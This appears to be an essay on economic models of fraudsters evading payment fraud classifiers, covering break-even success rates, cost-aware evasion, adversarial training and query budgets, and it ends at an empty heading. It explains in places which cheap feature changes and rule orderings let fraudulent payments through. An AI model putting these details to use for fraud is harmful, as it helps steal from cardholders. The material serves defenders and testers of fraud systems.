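# Modelling economically rational attackers on fraud detection: query budgets, decision boundaries and evasion rates

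## Fraud classifiers, decision boundaries and evasion

Banks, card issuers and payment processors detect fraud mostly with classifiers, programs that take a description of a payment and label it fraudulent or legitimate, usually while the customer waits. Fraudsters see which payments go through, change how they spend on a stolen card, and try again. Each attempt uses something up, such as a card that the bank may block or a few days of waiting. An economically rational attacker weighs these losses against the money a successful fraud brings in, and gives up on a target when another attempt is no longer worthwhile.

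According to the European Banking Authority and European Central Bank's *2025 Report on Payment Fraud* (2025), which uses data that payment firms must report, 17.06 million of the 111.05 billion payments on European-issued cards in 2024 were fraudulent. These made up only 0.015% of payments and were worth about €1.3 billion. Remote payments, mostly online ones, accounted for 18% of card payments but about 83% of card fraud.

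### From payment to verdict

A payment reaches the classifier as a list of features. Raw features come with the transaction itself and include the amount, the time, the device, the merchant and its country, and the brand of the card. The Fraud Detection Handbook's *Machine learning for credit card fraud detection* calls it close to impossible to separate fraud from genuine spending on raw information alone. A €120 pair of shoes looks the same whoever holds the card. The system therefore adds aggregated features, which it computes from the history of the card or of the merchant's terminal, such as the cardholder's average spend and the number of payments on the card in the last hour. A thief with a stolen card number chooses the amount and the shop, but normally doesn't know what the owner bought last week.

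A model trained on past payments turns the features into a score, often an estimated probability of fraud. The model works alongside hand-written rules, such as "decline if the amount is above €1,000". Systems differ in how they combine the two. *ARMS* (Aparício, Barata and colleagues, 2020) describes a system at Feedzai, a company that builds fraud detection software, in which the model scores each payment first. Rules then use the score and the features to accept the payment, decline it or send it to an analyst. If several rules fire, the one with the highest priority applies. The Fraud Detection Handbook's *Credit card fraud detection system* describes a system in which simple blocking rules run first, within milliseconds. Every payment that passes them goes through, and the model scores it only afterwards, in time to block the card against further fraud.

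Anyone testing such a system needs to know which design it uses, because that affects what a fraudster earns when the model catches a fraud. The fraudster earns nothing under the first design, but under the second may keep the proceeds of the first payment and lose the card.

A fraud detection system turns a score into a decision using a threshold, a cut-off above which it acts. The four possible outcomes are approve, decline, challenge and review. The *Rules reference* from Stripe, a large payment processor, has a rule type for each. In Stripe's rules, a challenge is a request for 3D Secure, a protocol in which the customer's bank may ask for proof of identity before the payment proceeds. A review lets the payment through and charges the card, and the merchant looks at the order afterwards. "Review" and "approve" can therefore look identical to a fraudster at the checkout.

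The order of rules can matter more than the quality of the model. Stripe's allow rules override its block rules, and its documentation includes a sample rule set that begins by allowing every payment under $10. Under those rules, a $9 payment goes through no matter how high its risk score is.

### The boundary, drawn in two features

The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the verdict changes from "fraud" to "legitimate". An invented classifier with two features shows what it looks like. Let the score be

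score = 30 + (amount in euros ÷ 10) − (days since the device first appeared with this card)

and let the system decline anything that scores 60 or more. Put device age on the horizontal axis and amount on the vertical one, and the boundary is a rising straight line: €300 for a brand-new device, €400 for one that is ten days old, €500 at twenty days. Payments on or above the line fail and payments below it pass. Now add the rule that declines everything above €1,000. From a device age of 70 days onwards the sloping line gives way to a flat ceiling.

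A fraudster who tries to take €400 from a new device scores 70 and fails. Two simple ways to pass are to ask for €299, giving up €101, or to register the device and wait eleven days, during which the cardholder may notice the theft. Both work equally well against the classifier, so the better choice depends entirely on how much the fraudster loses by each.

An attacker's attempts to find the decision boundary can move it. Suppose the score also rises by 10 for every earlier attempt on the same card in the past hour. (Stripe offers merchants a count of this kind, which excludes the payment in progress.) After one failed attempt, the limit for a new device drops from €300 to €200. In the standard laboratory test of image classifiers, by contrast, a picture of a cat gets the same label however many similar pictures came before it.

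### Evasion, and what the attacker sees

Evasion means changing a fraudulent input so that a trained classifier accepts it. *Adversarial classification* (2018) gives the example of a fraudster who finds that one huge payment tends to set off an alarm and switches to smaller, more frequent ones. This may not help against a system that also counts payments per hour. Poisoning means corrupting the data or updates from which the model learns, so that the model itself is wrong. Model extraction means using a system's answers to build a copy of the model, and it can succeed even if no fraud gets through. *When AI Meets Wall Street* (Zeng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks on financial AI, places poisoning at the stage where firms train and update their models, and attacks on the decision boundary at the stage where the models are in use.

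How hard it is to evade a model depends on what the attacker knows about it. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (Dyrmishi, Djilani and colleagues, 2025) reviews 53 studies of attacks on models that, like fraud models, work on rows of data, and describes the usual three levels of attacker knowledge. A white-box attacker knows everything about the model, including its parameters and training data. A grey-box attacker knows part of this, such as the type of model or the training data. A black-box attacker sees only the model's inputs and outputs.

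Real fraudsters don't fit these levels neatly. *FRAUD-RLA* (Lunghi, Molinghen and colleagues, 2025), a study of attacks on card fraud detection, assumes an attacker who may know how the system builds its features and what general kind of model it uses, but not the model's weights or the aggregated features of the card being used. This is closer to grey-box by the review's definitions, but *FRAUD-RLA* classes the attack as black-box. In this broader usage, which is more practical for fraud, a black-box attacker sees the system's outputs but not the model's parameters, and the tester states separately what else the attacker knows.

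Attackers also differ in the feedback they get from each query, meaning each input whose verdict they can observe. If the feedback includes a risk score, the attacker can tell that a change from 85 to 72 was progress, even though both payments were declined. If it is only "accepted" or "declined", the attacker can't tell whether a change helped until the verdict changes. Attacks that use only the verdict are called decision-based attacks. They are the natural model for a thief at a checkout, since processors show risk scores to merchants and not to shoppers. The verdict is also noisy, because a card can be declined when the account is empty or over its spending limit, and the fraudster learns nothing about the fraud model from those declines.

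### Why the threshold can't simply come down

Lowering the score at which a system declines payments stops more fraud but also catches more legitimate payments. A false positive is a legitimate payment that the system flags, and a false negative is a fraud that it accepts. Aparício and colleagues count both declined payments and those sent for manual review as flagged, because review also costs money and delays honest customers.

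At the 0.068% fraud rate that the EBA and ECB report for 2024, a million remote card payments contain 680 frauds. A classifier that approved every payment would be right 99.93% of the time, so plain accuracy is useless here. In an invented example, a threshold of 70 flags 80% of frauds and 0.5% of legitimate payments, while a threshold of 50 flags 90% and 2%.

| | Threshold 70 | Threshold 50 |
|---|---|---|
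| Frauds flagged | 544 | 612 |
| Frauds missed | 136 | 68 |
| Legitimate payments flagged | 4,997 | 19,986 |
| Legitimate payments flagged per fraud flagged | 9 | 33 |

The lower threshold halves the missed fraud, but it flags 14,989 more honest customers to stop 68 more frauds, or about 220 customers per fraud. The average fraudulent card payment in the European data was €76, so those 68 frauds are worth roughly €5,200. The change therefore pays for itself only if each wrongly flagged customer costs less than about 34 cents, and an analyst's time alone would cost more than that. This estimate is rough because the €76 average covers fraud on all card payments, not just remote ones, and the 0.068% fraud rate counts only frauds that went through, so the share among attempted payments is presumably higher. Still, the fraud rate would have to be much higher to make the lower threshold attractive.

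Firms can adjust how strictly they block payments. Stripe's *Risk setting and risk controls* describes settings that let a merchant choose between more protection and more revenue, with an estimate of the effect on both. It also describes a control that blocks more risky payments while an account is under unusual fraud pressure and relaxes afterwards. An attacker who probes heavily enough to trigger this control may therefore face a stricter threshold than at the start.

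### Where distance fails as a yardstick

Most research on fooling classifiers developed around images. The usual test is to start with an input x that the model classifies correctly and look for an altered version x′ that the model gets wrong, subject to ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε. Here ‖x′ − x‖ is the distance between the two inputs, such as the total change across all pixels, and ε is a small limit on that distance. For images, the limit is meant to keep the change small enough that a person looking at the picture sees nothing odd.

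People review very few card payments. The Fraud Detection Handbook notes that investigators can check only a handful of alerts a day, and those alerts are for payments the system has already flagged. Lunghi and colleagues conclude that a fraudster only has to get past the automatic checks and has no reason to keep changes imperceptible. That seems right for the moment of payment, but it leaves out the cardholder, who often spots the fraud on a statement and disputes it. Because this happens after the money has gone and shortens the life of the card, it belongs in the attacker's costs rather than in a limit on how far a transaction can be altered.

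The image test also assigns no cost to attempts. A typical attack on an image classifier submits many trial images to search along the decision boundary, then submits the finished image. A fraudster cannot rehearse this way, because every trial is a payment on a real card and the supply of cards is limited. An attack that needs thousands of queries can therefore be very effective in a laboratory but useless to a fraudster with thirty cards.

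The standard success rate in this literature is the share of altered inputs that the model misclassifies, with each input counted equally regardless of the amount of money involved. A fraudster who gets nine €5 payments through and loses a card attempting a €2,000 payment has a 90% success rate but has obtained only €45.

Distance can't stand in for cost either. In the two-feature example, the fraudster could cross the boundary by giving up €101 or by waiting eleven days. Which change is "smaller" depends on whether the tester records amounts in euros or in hundreds of euros, but that choice doesn't affect the fraudster's costs. Dyrmishi and colleagues illustrate the vulnerability of fraud models with a payment that passes once its amount changes from €100 to €101. Any boundary has pairs of points like that on either side, so the example alone isn't alarming. A tester wants to know whether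 the payments a fraudster would like to make lie near the boundary, and what it costs to get them across.

### From spam filters to images and back to costs

Research on evasion considered costs from the start. In *Adversarial Classification*, Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) treated classification as a game between a classifier and an adversary, both with costs and gains. They tested the idea on spam, where senders were adding innocent words to their messages, and named fraud detection as another field that needed it. Their adversary knows the classifier completely and leaves a message alone if disguising it would cost more than it brings in. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, called the assumption of complete knowledge unrealistic and dropped it. Their attacker learns by sending examples and seeing which ones the filter marks as malicious, and needs to find only one low-cost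 example that passes, not the whole boundary. They also considered card fraud, where a fraudster who forgoes certain purchases is less likely to be caught but also earns less. From about 2014, attention moved to deep neural networks and images, where researchers had unlimited queries and used distance in place of cost. Work on fraud has since had to reintroduce costs. Lunghi and colleagues give their attacker a fixed number of rounds, each of them a real transaction, and count how many frauds succeed before the rounds run out.

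## Writing down what the attacker gains, pays and maximises

Whether a fraudster makes another attempt depends on four quantities. Let p be the probability that the system accepts the payment, g the gain if it does, f the cost of a failure, such as a blocked card, and a the cost of trying, which the fraudster pays either way. The expected utility of the attempt is

p·g − (1 − p)·f − a

Walking away is worth zero, so a rational attacker goes ahead only if this comes out above zero. Collecting the terms in p gives the break-even condition:

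p > (a + f) ÷ (g + f)

Suppose a successful fraud brings in $150, a failure costs $15 and each attempt costs $2. The fraudster breaks even if 17 ÷ 165, or about 10.3%, of attempts succeed. The fraudster loses an average of 50 cents per attempt against a detector that stops 90% of these frauds, but makes an average of $2.80 against one that stops 88%.

*Unknown Presentation Attack Detection Against Rational Attackers* (Khodabakhsh and Akhtar, 2021) uses the same payoff for people who try to fool face recognition with forged faces, except that its p is the probability of detection. Because attack costs are hard to measure, the paper sets them to zero for every method the attacker can afford. The attacker then always picks the method that is hardest to detect. That prediction can be wrong when costs are included. If the fraudster above can pass 40% of the time at $2 a try, or 50% of the time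 by spending $25 a try on an older customer account, the cheaper method earns $49 per attempt and the older account earns $42.50. This is because the ten extra points of acceptance are worth $16.50, a tenth of g + f, while the older account costs $23 more.

### What goes into each term

The gain is what the fraudster ends up with, which is usually less than the amount on the card statement. *Interview With A Financial Vampire*, an article on the payments news site PYMNTS, gives an example. A fraudster buys a card for $20, uses it to order ten toy robots that retail for $120 to $200, and resells them for $120 each. If the shop charges $200 each, the fraudster turns $2,000 of fraudulent payments into $1,200.

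The $20 paid for the card is easy to count twice. It affects f, because a decline that makes the card unusable forces the fraudster to buy another or, if good cards are scarce, to give up the purchases this one would still have paid for. It doesn't belong in a, because once the fraudster owns the card, the $20 is spent whatever happens next.

An attacker's costs also include what he could have earned in the time he spends on fraud. *A Profitless Endeavor*, an economic analysis of phishing (stealing passwords and card details with fake messages and websites), argues that newcomers keep entering until the average phisher earns only what he could have made doing something else. If card fraud works similarly, a has to include these forgone earnings. In the example, adding $10 of them per attempt raises the break-even point from 10.3% to 16.4%.

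Halving the gain to $75 raises the break-even success rate to 18.9%, and doubling the failure cost to $30 raises it to 17.8%. Doubling the $2 cost of trying raises it only to 11.5%. Dollar for dollar, though, a charge on every attempt deters slightly more than a penalty on failures, because the fraudster pays it even when the fraud succeeds.

### Three objectives

So far the fraudster has only chosen whether to submit one version of the payment. In practice, the fraudster could also submit the same purchase from another device, with another email address, or for a smaller amount. The feasible set contains every version the fraudster could actually produce. *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness* (Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso, 2023) gives three objectives for an attacker choosing from this set. Let x be the original fraud, x′ an altered version, and c(x,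 x′) the cost in dollars of changing x into x′.

- Cost-bounded: find any accepted x′ with c(x, x′) ≤ ε.
- Utility-bounded: find any accepted x′ with g(x′) − c(x, x′) ≥ τ.
- Profit-maximising: find the accepted x′ with the largest g(x′) − c(x, x′), subject to c(x, x′) ≤ ε.

Here ε is the most the attacker will spend on disguising one fraud, and τ is the smallest profit worth having.

None of these contains p or f. The attacker in this study can check x′ against the classifier first and use it only if it passes, so no failure ever costs anything. A fraudster who has to commit before seeing the verdict would instead maximise

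p(x′)·g(x′) − (1 − p(x′))·f − a − c(x, x′)

and would still walk away if no version came out above zero.

Three hypothetical frauds show how the cost-bounded and utility-bounded objectives differ. The attacker has ε = $30 under the cost-bounded objective and τ = $10 under the utility-bounded one.

| Gain | Cheapest disguise that passes | Cost-bounded attacker | Utility-bounded attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
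| $20 | $20.20 | Attacks, loses $0.20 | Leaves it |
| $150 | $0.30 | Attacks, makes $149.70 | Attacks, makes $149.70 |
| $1,000 | $40 | Leaves it | Attacks, makes $960 |

The cost-bounded attacker loses money on the small fraud and passes up the big one. The objective is still useful when a tester knows roughly what fraudsters spend but not what each fraud is worth. It also has the same form as the distance limit in image research, so existing attack and training methods carry over with dollars in place of distance.

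Under the utility-bounded objective, the attacker's budget grows with the gain. If the disguise doesn't change the gain, the objective gives each fraud its own spending limit, ε(x) = g(x) − τ. With τ = $10, an attacker would be willing to spend up to $990 disguising a $1,000 fraud. The objective assumes the attacker has that much money.

Maximising profit under a spending cap comes closest to how a rational attacker behaves. It also distinguishes between evasions that a cost-bounded attacker treats as equally good. Suppose a fraudster can get a $150 payment through either by cutting it to $120 and switching device for 10 cents, or by keeping the full amount and getting a different type of card for $20. The first option leaves $119.90 and the second $130, but a cost-bounded attacker with $30 to spend would accept either. With the profit objective, the tester has to keep searching after the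 first success. Kireev and colleagues tried this objective in preliminary experiments and got nearly the same results as with the cost-bounded one, but in their main setup an evasion can't change the gain, which removes most of the difference between the two.

*FraudBench* (Zeng, Bi and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for attacks on fraud and credit-risk models, still uses a distance limit, allowing each processed feature to move by at most 0.1. It encodes a category such as card type as a row of zeros with a single one, so switching category means changing two entries by 1 each. The limit therefore rules out changing card type, however much a fraudster would pay to do it.

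### What the attack earned

Kireev and colleagues tested their attack on three datasets: TwitterBot, with about 3,400 Twitter accounts, some of them bots; HomeCredit, with 300,000 home-loan applicants; and IEEE-CIS, with about 600,000 financial transactions, some of them fraudulent. On IEEE-CIS, the attacker can change three features, at a cost of $0.10 for the device type, $0.20 for the email domain and $20 for the type of payment card. The $20 figure comes from prices on US darknet markets. The attacker gains the transaction amount.

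An attacker can change 28 features in HomeCredit. Changing the weekday of the application costs 10 cents, for example, and a forged diploma costs $1,000. To raise a credit score, the attacker pays someone with excellent credit to share an account. Each deal costs $10,000 and halves the gap to a perfect score of 1, so going from 0.5 to 0.75 costs as much as going from 0.9 to 0.95. By a distance measure, the first change would be five times as large.

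The attack is a greedy search that starts from the original input and scores every version that differs in one feature. It then moves to the version with the largest improvement in score per dollar and repeats until the verdict changes or no options remain. Compared with an exhaustive search for the cheapest evasion, the median cost was the same and the average was 1.8 times as high, with a few outliers above 100 times.

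On IEEE-CIS the attack succeeded on 45% of correctly classified inputs with a limit of $10, and on 57% with a limit of $30, averaged over three models. The prices explain the two limits. All three changes together cost $20.30, so $10 buys a new device and email domain, and $30 buys everything on the list. Thirty cents' worth of disguise therefore does most of the work, and the $20 card adds about 11 points. (With no limit at all the study gives 68%, which is hard to square with these prices. Wider versions of the same search give 56% to 57%.)

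The average combines very different results across models. Average profit per successful attack ranged from about $10 to about $125. The highest figure was against TabNet, a neural network for tabular data, where nearly every attack succeeded. The success rate against logistic regression, a much simpler model, was at least 50 percentage points lower, but that model was only 62% accurate before the attacks.

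These profits are probably too high, because they are calculated as if the attacker keeps the whole transaction amount. If stolen goods sell for 60% of their price, as the robots did at the $200 price, the $125 profit falls to between $67 and $75, since no disguise costs more than $20.30. The $10 profit becomes something between a $6 profit and a $2 loss, so a rational attacker might not attack that model.

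The choice of objective made little difference on IEEE-CIS, where 56% of attacks succeeded when the disguise could cost no more than the gain. It made a large difference on TwitterBot, where the success rate was 80% with a flat limit of $1,000 per account and 22% when the gain had to cover the cost. Most of those bot accounts could evade detection, but usually at a cost greater than the gain. The 22% itself means little, because the gain on TwitterBot is the number of followers, counted as dollars.

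A bigger reservation is that Kireev and colleagues charge the attacker for changing features but not for looking up the classifier's score, and their search needs thousands of lookups. At even 10 cents each, 1,250 lookups would use up the $125 profit, before counting any cards lost to declines (the next section covers how to price queries). The search also needs scores, which a thief at a checkout doesn't see. The results are best read as what an attacker could earn with free and unlimited access to the model, for example through a leaked copy.

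### When the defender trains against the wrong attacker

The same study tested adversarial training, a defence that trains the model on inputs a simulated attacker has altered. The defender has to choose the simulated attacker's objective. A cost-bounded defence gives the attacker the same budget for every input, while a utility-bounded defence gives it a larger budget where more money is at stake.

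Kireev and colleagues compared these defences with two baselines. The clean model has no defence. The robust model ignores every feature the attacker can change, so the attacks in the study can't change its output. A defence is worth using only if it's more robust than the clean model and more accurate than the robust model.

| Average accuracy | TwitterBot | IEEE-CIS | HomeCredit |
|---|---|---|---|
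| Clean baseline | 77.5% | 75.5% | 68.0% |
| Robust baseline | 77.3% | 68.5% | 55.6% |
| Random baseline | 56.6% | 50.0% | 50.1% |

On TwitterBot, dropping the changeable features lowers accuracy by only 0.2 points, so a more complex defence is unnecessary. Dropping them lowers accuracy by 7 points on IEEE-CIS and by over 12 on HomeCredit, so adversarial training could do better there. The 50% random baseline suggests that the test data had equal numbers of each class, which would explain why these accuracies look low for fraud detection.

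Training mostly worked when the defender guessed the attacker's objective correctly. Against the cost-bounded defence, a cost-bounded attacker made substantial profits only by spending more than the defender had assumed. For example, a defender who planned for a $10 budget did badly against an attacker with $1,000. On IEEE-CIS, the utility-bounded defence failed only against attackers who would accept less profit than the defender had planned for. It was less effective on HomeCredit, but even a loose version, designed only for attackers wanting at least $1 million, cut the attack's success rate by 40% without hurting accuracy.

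The utility-bounded defence also helped against cost-bounded attackers on both datasets, but the cost-bounded defence did not reliably help against utility-bounded attackers. On IEEE-CIS it gave some protection, but with a $30 budget it lost so much accuracy that dropping the features was better. On HomeCredit it barely improved on the undefended model, and training with a $4,000 budget increased the attacker's utility.

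Kireev and colleagues conclude that a defender who doesn't know the attacker's objective should use the utility-bounded defence. That seems right on this evidence, but the rise in utility is ambiguous because the study defines utility as the average profit of successful attacks. A defence that stops only small frauds raises this average even as the attacker's total income falls. For example, if it blocks a $100 fraud and misses a $1,000 one, the average rises from $550 to $1,000 while the total falls from $1,100 to $1,000. The HomeCredit attacker may have made more in total after training, or may just have been left with the larger loans. Either way, the defence failed to stop the more valuable frauds. Testers can avoid the ambiguity by reporting total profit over all the frauds they tried, including those that failed.

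In an additional experiment on IEEE-CIS, Kireev and colleagues tested the utility-bounded defence against an attacker who could change the transaction amount, and therefore the gain. All the trained models still beat the undefended one, but stricter training no longer reliably gave more protection. Some models trained against attackers who would settle for small profits did worse than models trained only against attackers who wanted large ones. Kireev and colleagues suspect the cause is that training had assumed a fixed gain. This should worry anyone who plans to use the defence on payments, because real fraudsters choose the amount.

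### Do fraudsters calculate like this?

The break-even formula assumes that attackers want money, know their odds and act on them. The first assumption is well supported in finance. In Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026), 98% of breaches at financial and insurance firms had a financial motive and 3% involved espionage, with some overlap. In education the figures were 78% and 21%. These figures cover breaches rather than card fraud, but card fraud is even less useful for espionage.

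Attackers are not always motivated by money alone. *Understanding motivations and characteristics of financially-motivated cybercriminals* (2022) surveyed 16 practitioners in law enforcement and related work, who most often named financial gain together with a feeling of power and status as motives. Help Net Security's *What motivates youngsters to get into cybercrime?* covers a report by the UK's National Crime Agency, based partly on interviews with offenders, in which young people cared more about the challenge and their online reputation than about money.

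The formula can account for some of this. If success also brings status that the fraudster values at $50, g rises to $200 and break-even falls from 10.3% to 7.9%. Enjoyment of the attempt itself is harder to handle because it reduces a. A fraudster who values the fun of each attempt at $17 will keep going even if the system never accepts one.

Fraudsters may also misjudge the odds. According to the *Deterrence* entry in the Encyclopedia of Criminology and Criminal Justice, people's beliefs about the risk of punishment have essentially no correlation with the actual risk where they live. Acceptance rates should be easier to learn than arrest rates, since fraudsters see within seconds whether a payment went through, while an arrest may come years later or never. Khodabakhsh and Akhtar assume that attackers learn their odds by trial and error and from each other. That's plausible for a gang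 running hundreds of cards, but much less so for a beginner with three.

Psychologists have found that people tend to overweight small probabilities and underweight large ones. *Behavioral and Game-Theoretic Security Investments in Interdependent Systems Modeled by Attack Graphs* (2020) uses a standard formula for this, in which a person treats a true probability p as

w(p) = exp(−(−ln p)^α)

where α = 1 means no distortion and smaller values mean more. With α = 0.7, a value picked for illustration, a 5% chance feels like 11.6%. That is above the 10.3% break-even point, so this fraudster attacks and loses $8.75 a time. Attempts stop only when the true acceptance rate falls below about 4%. The distortion also works in the defender's favour at times. For a small fraud with a break-even point of 60%, the same person would hold out for a true chance of 68%.

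Attackers can't be certain even of their own costs. *Nobody Sells Gold for the Price of Silver* (2009) describes the chat-room markets for stolen credentials as full of sellers who cheat their buyers. If half the cards sold for $20 don't work, a working card costs $40 on average.

An attack also takes skill. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, looked at a 2021 contest in which teams had to get phishing pages past a detector with as few queries as possible. The winners needed 320 queries and the third-placed team 608, and both relied only on their knowledge of the field. The winners submitted last and the third-placed team first, so using fewer queries may have taken the winners longer. Researchers rarely count this time. Among 88 papers on attacks against machine learning from leading security conferences, Apruzzese and colleagues found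 three that gave a cost in dollars, and none of those included human effort.

Experiments on working attackers are rare. Beltz, Doty and colleagues (2025), in *Guarding Against Malicious Biased Threats (GAMBiT) Experiments*, ran three, each with 19 or 20 skilled attackers who spent two eight-hour days breaking into a simulated company network. Two of the experiments included lures designed to trigger biases, such as a file pointing to passwords that offered a faster way in at a higher risk of detection. Kim, Carney and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Psychology & Cyber-Attack Tactics*, analysed 33 of the participants and found that scores on tests of reflective thinking, risk appetite and resistance to framing predicted which techniques people used, while expertise and the lures didn't.

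This is weaker evidence against rational attackers than it may sound. The technique counts varied 3.6 times as much as the statistical model allows for, which makes effects look more certain than they are. After the usual rough correction, none of the individual links between a test score and a technique would be statistically significant, though two of the four tests would still matter overall. The participants also weren't stealing money or being penalised for failing. The study gives some reason to think attackers have personal styles, but it doesn't show them choosing options that lose money.

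The rational attacker is a simplification, but it isn't clear which more realistic model should replace it. *Learning Attacker's Bounded Rationality Model in Security Games* (2021) lists four models of imperfect decision-making and notes that researchers don't agree on which fits people best.

Adversarial risk analysis assumes less knowledge of the attacker. The defender puts probability distributions on whatever is unknown, including the attacker's goals, abilities and way of reasoning (*Adversarial Risk Analysis (Overview)*, 2020). *Adversarial classification* applies this to evasion. The attacker still maximises expected utility, but the defender is uncertain about the attacker's utilities, beliefs and appetite for risk.

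As a simple example, suppose g = $150 and a = $2 as before, the system accepts 10% of attempts, and the cost of failure varies uniformly across fraudsters from $5 to $50. The attack then pays for those whose failure cost is below $14.44, or about 21% of them. This is more useful to a tester than knowing only that the attack doesn't pay when failure costs $15.

### How far a lower bound on costs will go

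Kireev and colleagues answer the objection that defenders can't know an attacker's costs by arguing that a lower bound is enough. A system that holds against an attacker with low costs also holds against anyone with higher ones. The same reasoning works for the break-even formula if the tester also puts an upper bound on the gain. Suppose no fraudster makes more than $300 from a payment, loses less than $5 on a failure or spends less than $1 on a try. The break-even success rate is then at least 6 ÷ 305, or about 2.0%. If the system accepts a smaller share of attempts than that, the attack loses money for every attacker within those limits.

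This is a good argument, and it covers much of the uncertainty above, because dud cards and clumsy attackers only raise costs. But it fails when the attacker's real cost is below the supposed lower bound. The IEEE-CIS experiment, for example, charges the full price of a $20 card to each disguised transaction, but the fraudster with the toy robots used one $20 card for ten purchases, so the card cost $2 per purchase. A defender who trained against the $20 price would have overestimated that fraudster's cost tenfold.

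A lower bound on costs also doesn't help against people who attack at a loss, either for fun or because they overestimate their chances. Some of their frauds still get through. For these attackers, the tester has to measure how much fraud the system accepts, regardless of what it costs them.

Caution also reduces accuracy. The safest lower bound on the attacker's costs is zero, but a defender who uses it has little choice but to ignore every feature an attacker can alter. On HomeCredit, the resulting model is right 55.6% of the time, compared with 50.1% for guessing.

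Finally, the argument applies only to a system that withstands the low-cost attacker, and training against that attacker doesn't guarantee that the system will. When the attacker could change the transaction amount, stricter assumptions in training didn't reliably produce stronger models. A tester therefore has to attack the finished model at the assumed costs, and then again at lower ones.

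## Turning the attacker's costs into a query budget

A query budget is the number of queries a tester allows the simulated attacker. Researchers who study evasion usually give it as a single total, which is enough when every query costs the same, as when an attacker pays a fixed fee per call to an image-recognition service. But a fraudster may lose the card when a payment is flagged, so a single total isn't enough for a fraud detector.

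Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, price flagged queries separately:

cost = Q_total·c0 + Q_flagged·c_flagged

Q_total is the total number of queries, and Q_flagged is the number that the system classifies as bad. The attacker pays the base cost c0 on every query and an additional c_flagged on each flagged one. c0 and c_flagged are the a and f of the break-even formula, applied to a whole search instead of a single attempt. Q_flagged depends only on the system's classifications, right or wrong, so it includes a holiday photo that a nudity filter blocks by mistake and excludes a pornographic photo that the filter misses.

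### How many queries the system flags

Debenedetti and colleagues ran five well-known decision-based attacks against a standard image classifier and counted both kinds of query. The classifier has no "bad" class, so they treated a query as flagged if it still got the label the attacker was trying to escape. The last column below applies the costs from the earlier fraud example, $2 for every query and $15 more for a flagged one.

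| Attack | Total queries | Flagged queries | Cost at $2 and $15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT | 9,731 | 4,975 (51%) | $94,087 |
| Boundary | 4,555 | 3,843 (84%) | $66,755 |
| Sign-OPT | 2,873 | 1,528 (53%) | $28,666 |
| HopSkipJump | 1,752 | 953 (54%) | $17,799 |
| HopSkipJump, per-pixel limit | 3,591 | 1,789 (50%) | $34,017 |
| RayS, per-pixel limit | 328 | 244 (74%) | $4,316 |

The attacks in the first four rows limit the overall change to the image and those in the last two limit the change to any one pixel, so the costs are comparable only within each group. OPT makes 2.1 times as many queries as the Boundary attack but costs only 1.4 times as much, because the classifier flags a smaller share of OPT's queries.

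In every row the classifier flags at least half the queries. These attacks make most of their queries close to the decision boundary, where a query is about equally likely to fall on either side. The same should be true of a similar search over payments. The query counts are less likely to apply to payments, because a payment has far fewer features than the many thousands of pixels in an image.

### The price ratio decides which attack is cheaper

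Debenedetti and colleagues also redesigned these attacks to avoid flagged queries. Their version of HopSkipJump reduces flagged queries from 953 to about 610 but raises unflagged queries from about 800 to 1.1 million. By the cost formula, it is cheaper than the original only if c_flagged is more than about 3,300 times c0.

Debenedetti and colleagues estimate from published rules that the real ratio on social platforms is 1,000 to 10,000, which leaves open whether the redesigned attack is worth using. Facebook restricts an account for a day after seven violations but lets users upload 1,000 photos to an album. Twitter (now X) allows 2,400 posts a day and suspends accounts after repeated violations, which they guess means five to ten. They also assume that an attack shouldn't take more than a few days. In three days, X's limit allows 7,200 posts against five to ten violations, a ratio of roughly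 700 to 1,400, so the lower end of their range looks better supported.

Counting only flagged queries can also be misleading, because it can underestimate how many accounts an attack needs. Salmani, Abdollahpoorrostam and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2025) point out in *Rewriting the Budget* that an attack like the redesigned HopSkipJump makes about a million unflagged queries for every hundred flagged ones. If X suspends an account after ten violations, the flagged queries use up ten accounts. If the attacker also opens a new account whenever one reaches its daily limit of 2,400 posts, the unflagged queries use up about 400.

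That second assumption is strict, because the limit resets every day. The 10 accounts the attacker needs anyway could make a million posts in about 42 days. The unflagged queries therefore use up time rather than accounts, and a tester who sets no deadline would treat them as nearly free.

### From flagged queries to accounts, and then to cards

Debenedetti and colleagues tested the RayS attack on a commercial detector of nude images. The detector flagged 172 of the ordinary version's 225 queries and 79 of the redesigned version's 311. At seven violations per account, the ordinary attack needs 25 accounts (172 ÷ 7, rounded up) and the redesigned one needs 12 (79 ÷ 7, rounded up).

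Each figure is for a single image and gives only about an even chance of success, because at that point half of the test images had a small enough disguise. Each is also based on losing an account after seven violations, although Facebook's penalty at that stage is a one-day restriction, and the 30-day restriction comes after ten. An attacker who waits out the first penalty and uses each account up to the tenth violation would need 18 accounts or 8.

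Attackers on payment systems mostly use up cards and devices. Suppose a bank blocks a card after two flagged payments, and a shop blocks a device after five. The ordinary attack's 172 flagged queries would use up 86 cards and 35 devices, and the redesigned attack's 79 would use up 40 cards and 16 devices.

This still leaves out the accepted queries. An unflagged post on a social network costs almost nothing, but an accepted payment uses part of a card's credit limit and appears on the owner's statement. If a card lasts for four accepted payments before the owner notices, each one uses a quarter of a card. The redesigned attack, with 232 accepted payments, then needs 98 cards in all, while the ordinary attack, with 53, needs 100. This removes almost all of the saving in cards, though the redesigned attack still needs fewer than half as many devices.

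We therefore can't assume that results about attacks that replace flagged queries with unflagged ones apply to payments without checking the prices. At $2 per payment and another $15 per flag, a flagged payment costs 8.5 times as much as an accepted one, far less than 1,000 times.

### Listing what each verdict uses up

A tester can build a budget by listing what each verdict uses up, pricing those items and working out which one runs out first. For card payments, the list might look like this:

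- An accepted payment uses some of the card's credit limit and gives the owner a chance to spot the theft. If the goods arrive, it also earns money.
- A flagged payment may cost the fraudster the card. It can also count against the account, device and delivery address that came with it.
- A payment refused because the card is dead or empty uses up the card's purchase price.
- A challenge ends the attempt unless the fraudster can also get hold of the one-time password. Recorded Future's *Annual Payment Fraud Intelligence Report*, from a company that monitors criminal markets, describes theft of these passwords as increasingly common in 2025.

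Every query also takes time. If the system counts recent attempts on a card, the fraudster has to space them out or face a stricter limit.

### What accounts and cards cost

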